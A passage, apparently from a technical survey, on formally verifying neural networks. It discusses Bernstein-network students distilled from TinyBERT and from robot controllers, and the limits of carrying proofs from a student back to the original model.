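A Bernstein activation can represent a square exactly, so the student becomes an ordinary Bernstein network with four layers and 1,395 neurons. For each of 43 sentences, Albool and Shoukry let every entry in the chosen word's vector vary by up to one standard deviation and computed an inner approximation of the set of vectors that keep the correct label.

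They then looked for real words whose vectors fall in these boxes and found 6,321, counting a word once for each box it falls in. BernBRS proved that 6,320 keep the label and left one undecided. When they put each word into its sentence and ran TinyBERT, the label stayed the same in all 6,321 cases. One example replaces "brutal" with "ruthless" in a positive comment about an actor's charisma.

The proofs apply to the student, while TinyBERT was only tested. The proofs keep the vectors of the other words fixed, but in a real sentence, changing one word also changes those vectors, because the first three blocks mix information between them. Even for the student, then, the proofs do not strictly cover the edited sentences. The test on TinyBERT does include the changes to the other words' vectors.

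The test is also easy. On average, about 150 of the 21,619 candidate words fall in each box, and none changed TinyBERT's predicted label. A method that always predicted an unchanged label would have scored 100%. A harder test would use boxes large enough to include words that change the label, and check whether the inner set excludes them.

### From the model to the original

Even when a distilled student agrees with the original model on most examples, a proof about the student is not a proof about the original. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that a simplified program can agree with a model on a dataset and still fail a formal equivalence check. In one counterexample, the model chooses a single quotation mark and the program chooses a double one.

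A bound on the difference between the two models would extend the result to the simulated robot. Suppose the linear model predicts the final tilt to within 0.1 radians for every state in the box. Then any state from which the simulated robot reaches 1 radian must reach at least 0.9 radians in the linear model. An over-approximation of the linear model's preimage for a target of at least 0.9 radians would therefore contain all such states. An inner approximation would need a target of at least 1.1 radians.

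Such a bound is difficult to prove when the original network is large. For small controllers, *Cocktail* (2021) describes a formal method that replaces the controller with a Bernstein polynomial, bounds the error and treats it as an extra disturbance. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical method for controllers that work from camera images. It distils them into small networks that take the state as input, measures the difference between the original and small networks on 60 random runs per region, and enlarges the small networks' forward reachable sets accordingly. With several small networks per task, 97.9% to 100% of the regions that this method certified were safe in simulation. The paper acknowledges that sampling makes the guarantee weaker than a formal proof.

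The verified network can also replace the original. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) does something similar with motion planners that have millions of neurons. A small verified controller follows the planner's proposed path, so the safety proof does not require analysing the planner. The TinyBERT student could replace the last block, since it classifies only about one fewer test sentence correctly (88.53% against 88.65%). The proofs would then apply to the block in use, though the first three blocks would still need analysis.

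How often this is practical depends on how well Bernstein networks perform. In *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations*, Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues (2026) trained them on two large particle-physics datasets. On one, a Bernstein network with 72,578 parameters outperformed a ReLU network with 9.8 million. But the comparison favours Bernstein networks, because it uses the smallest one that outperformed a ReLU network of fixed size. That ReLU network had 150 layers and was barely better than one a third of its size, so a much smaller ReLU network might have done almost as well.
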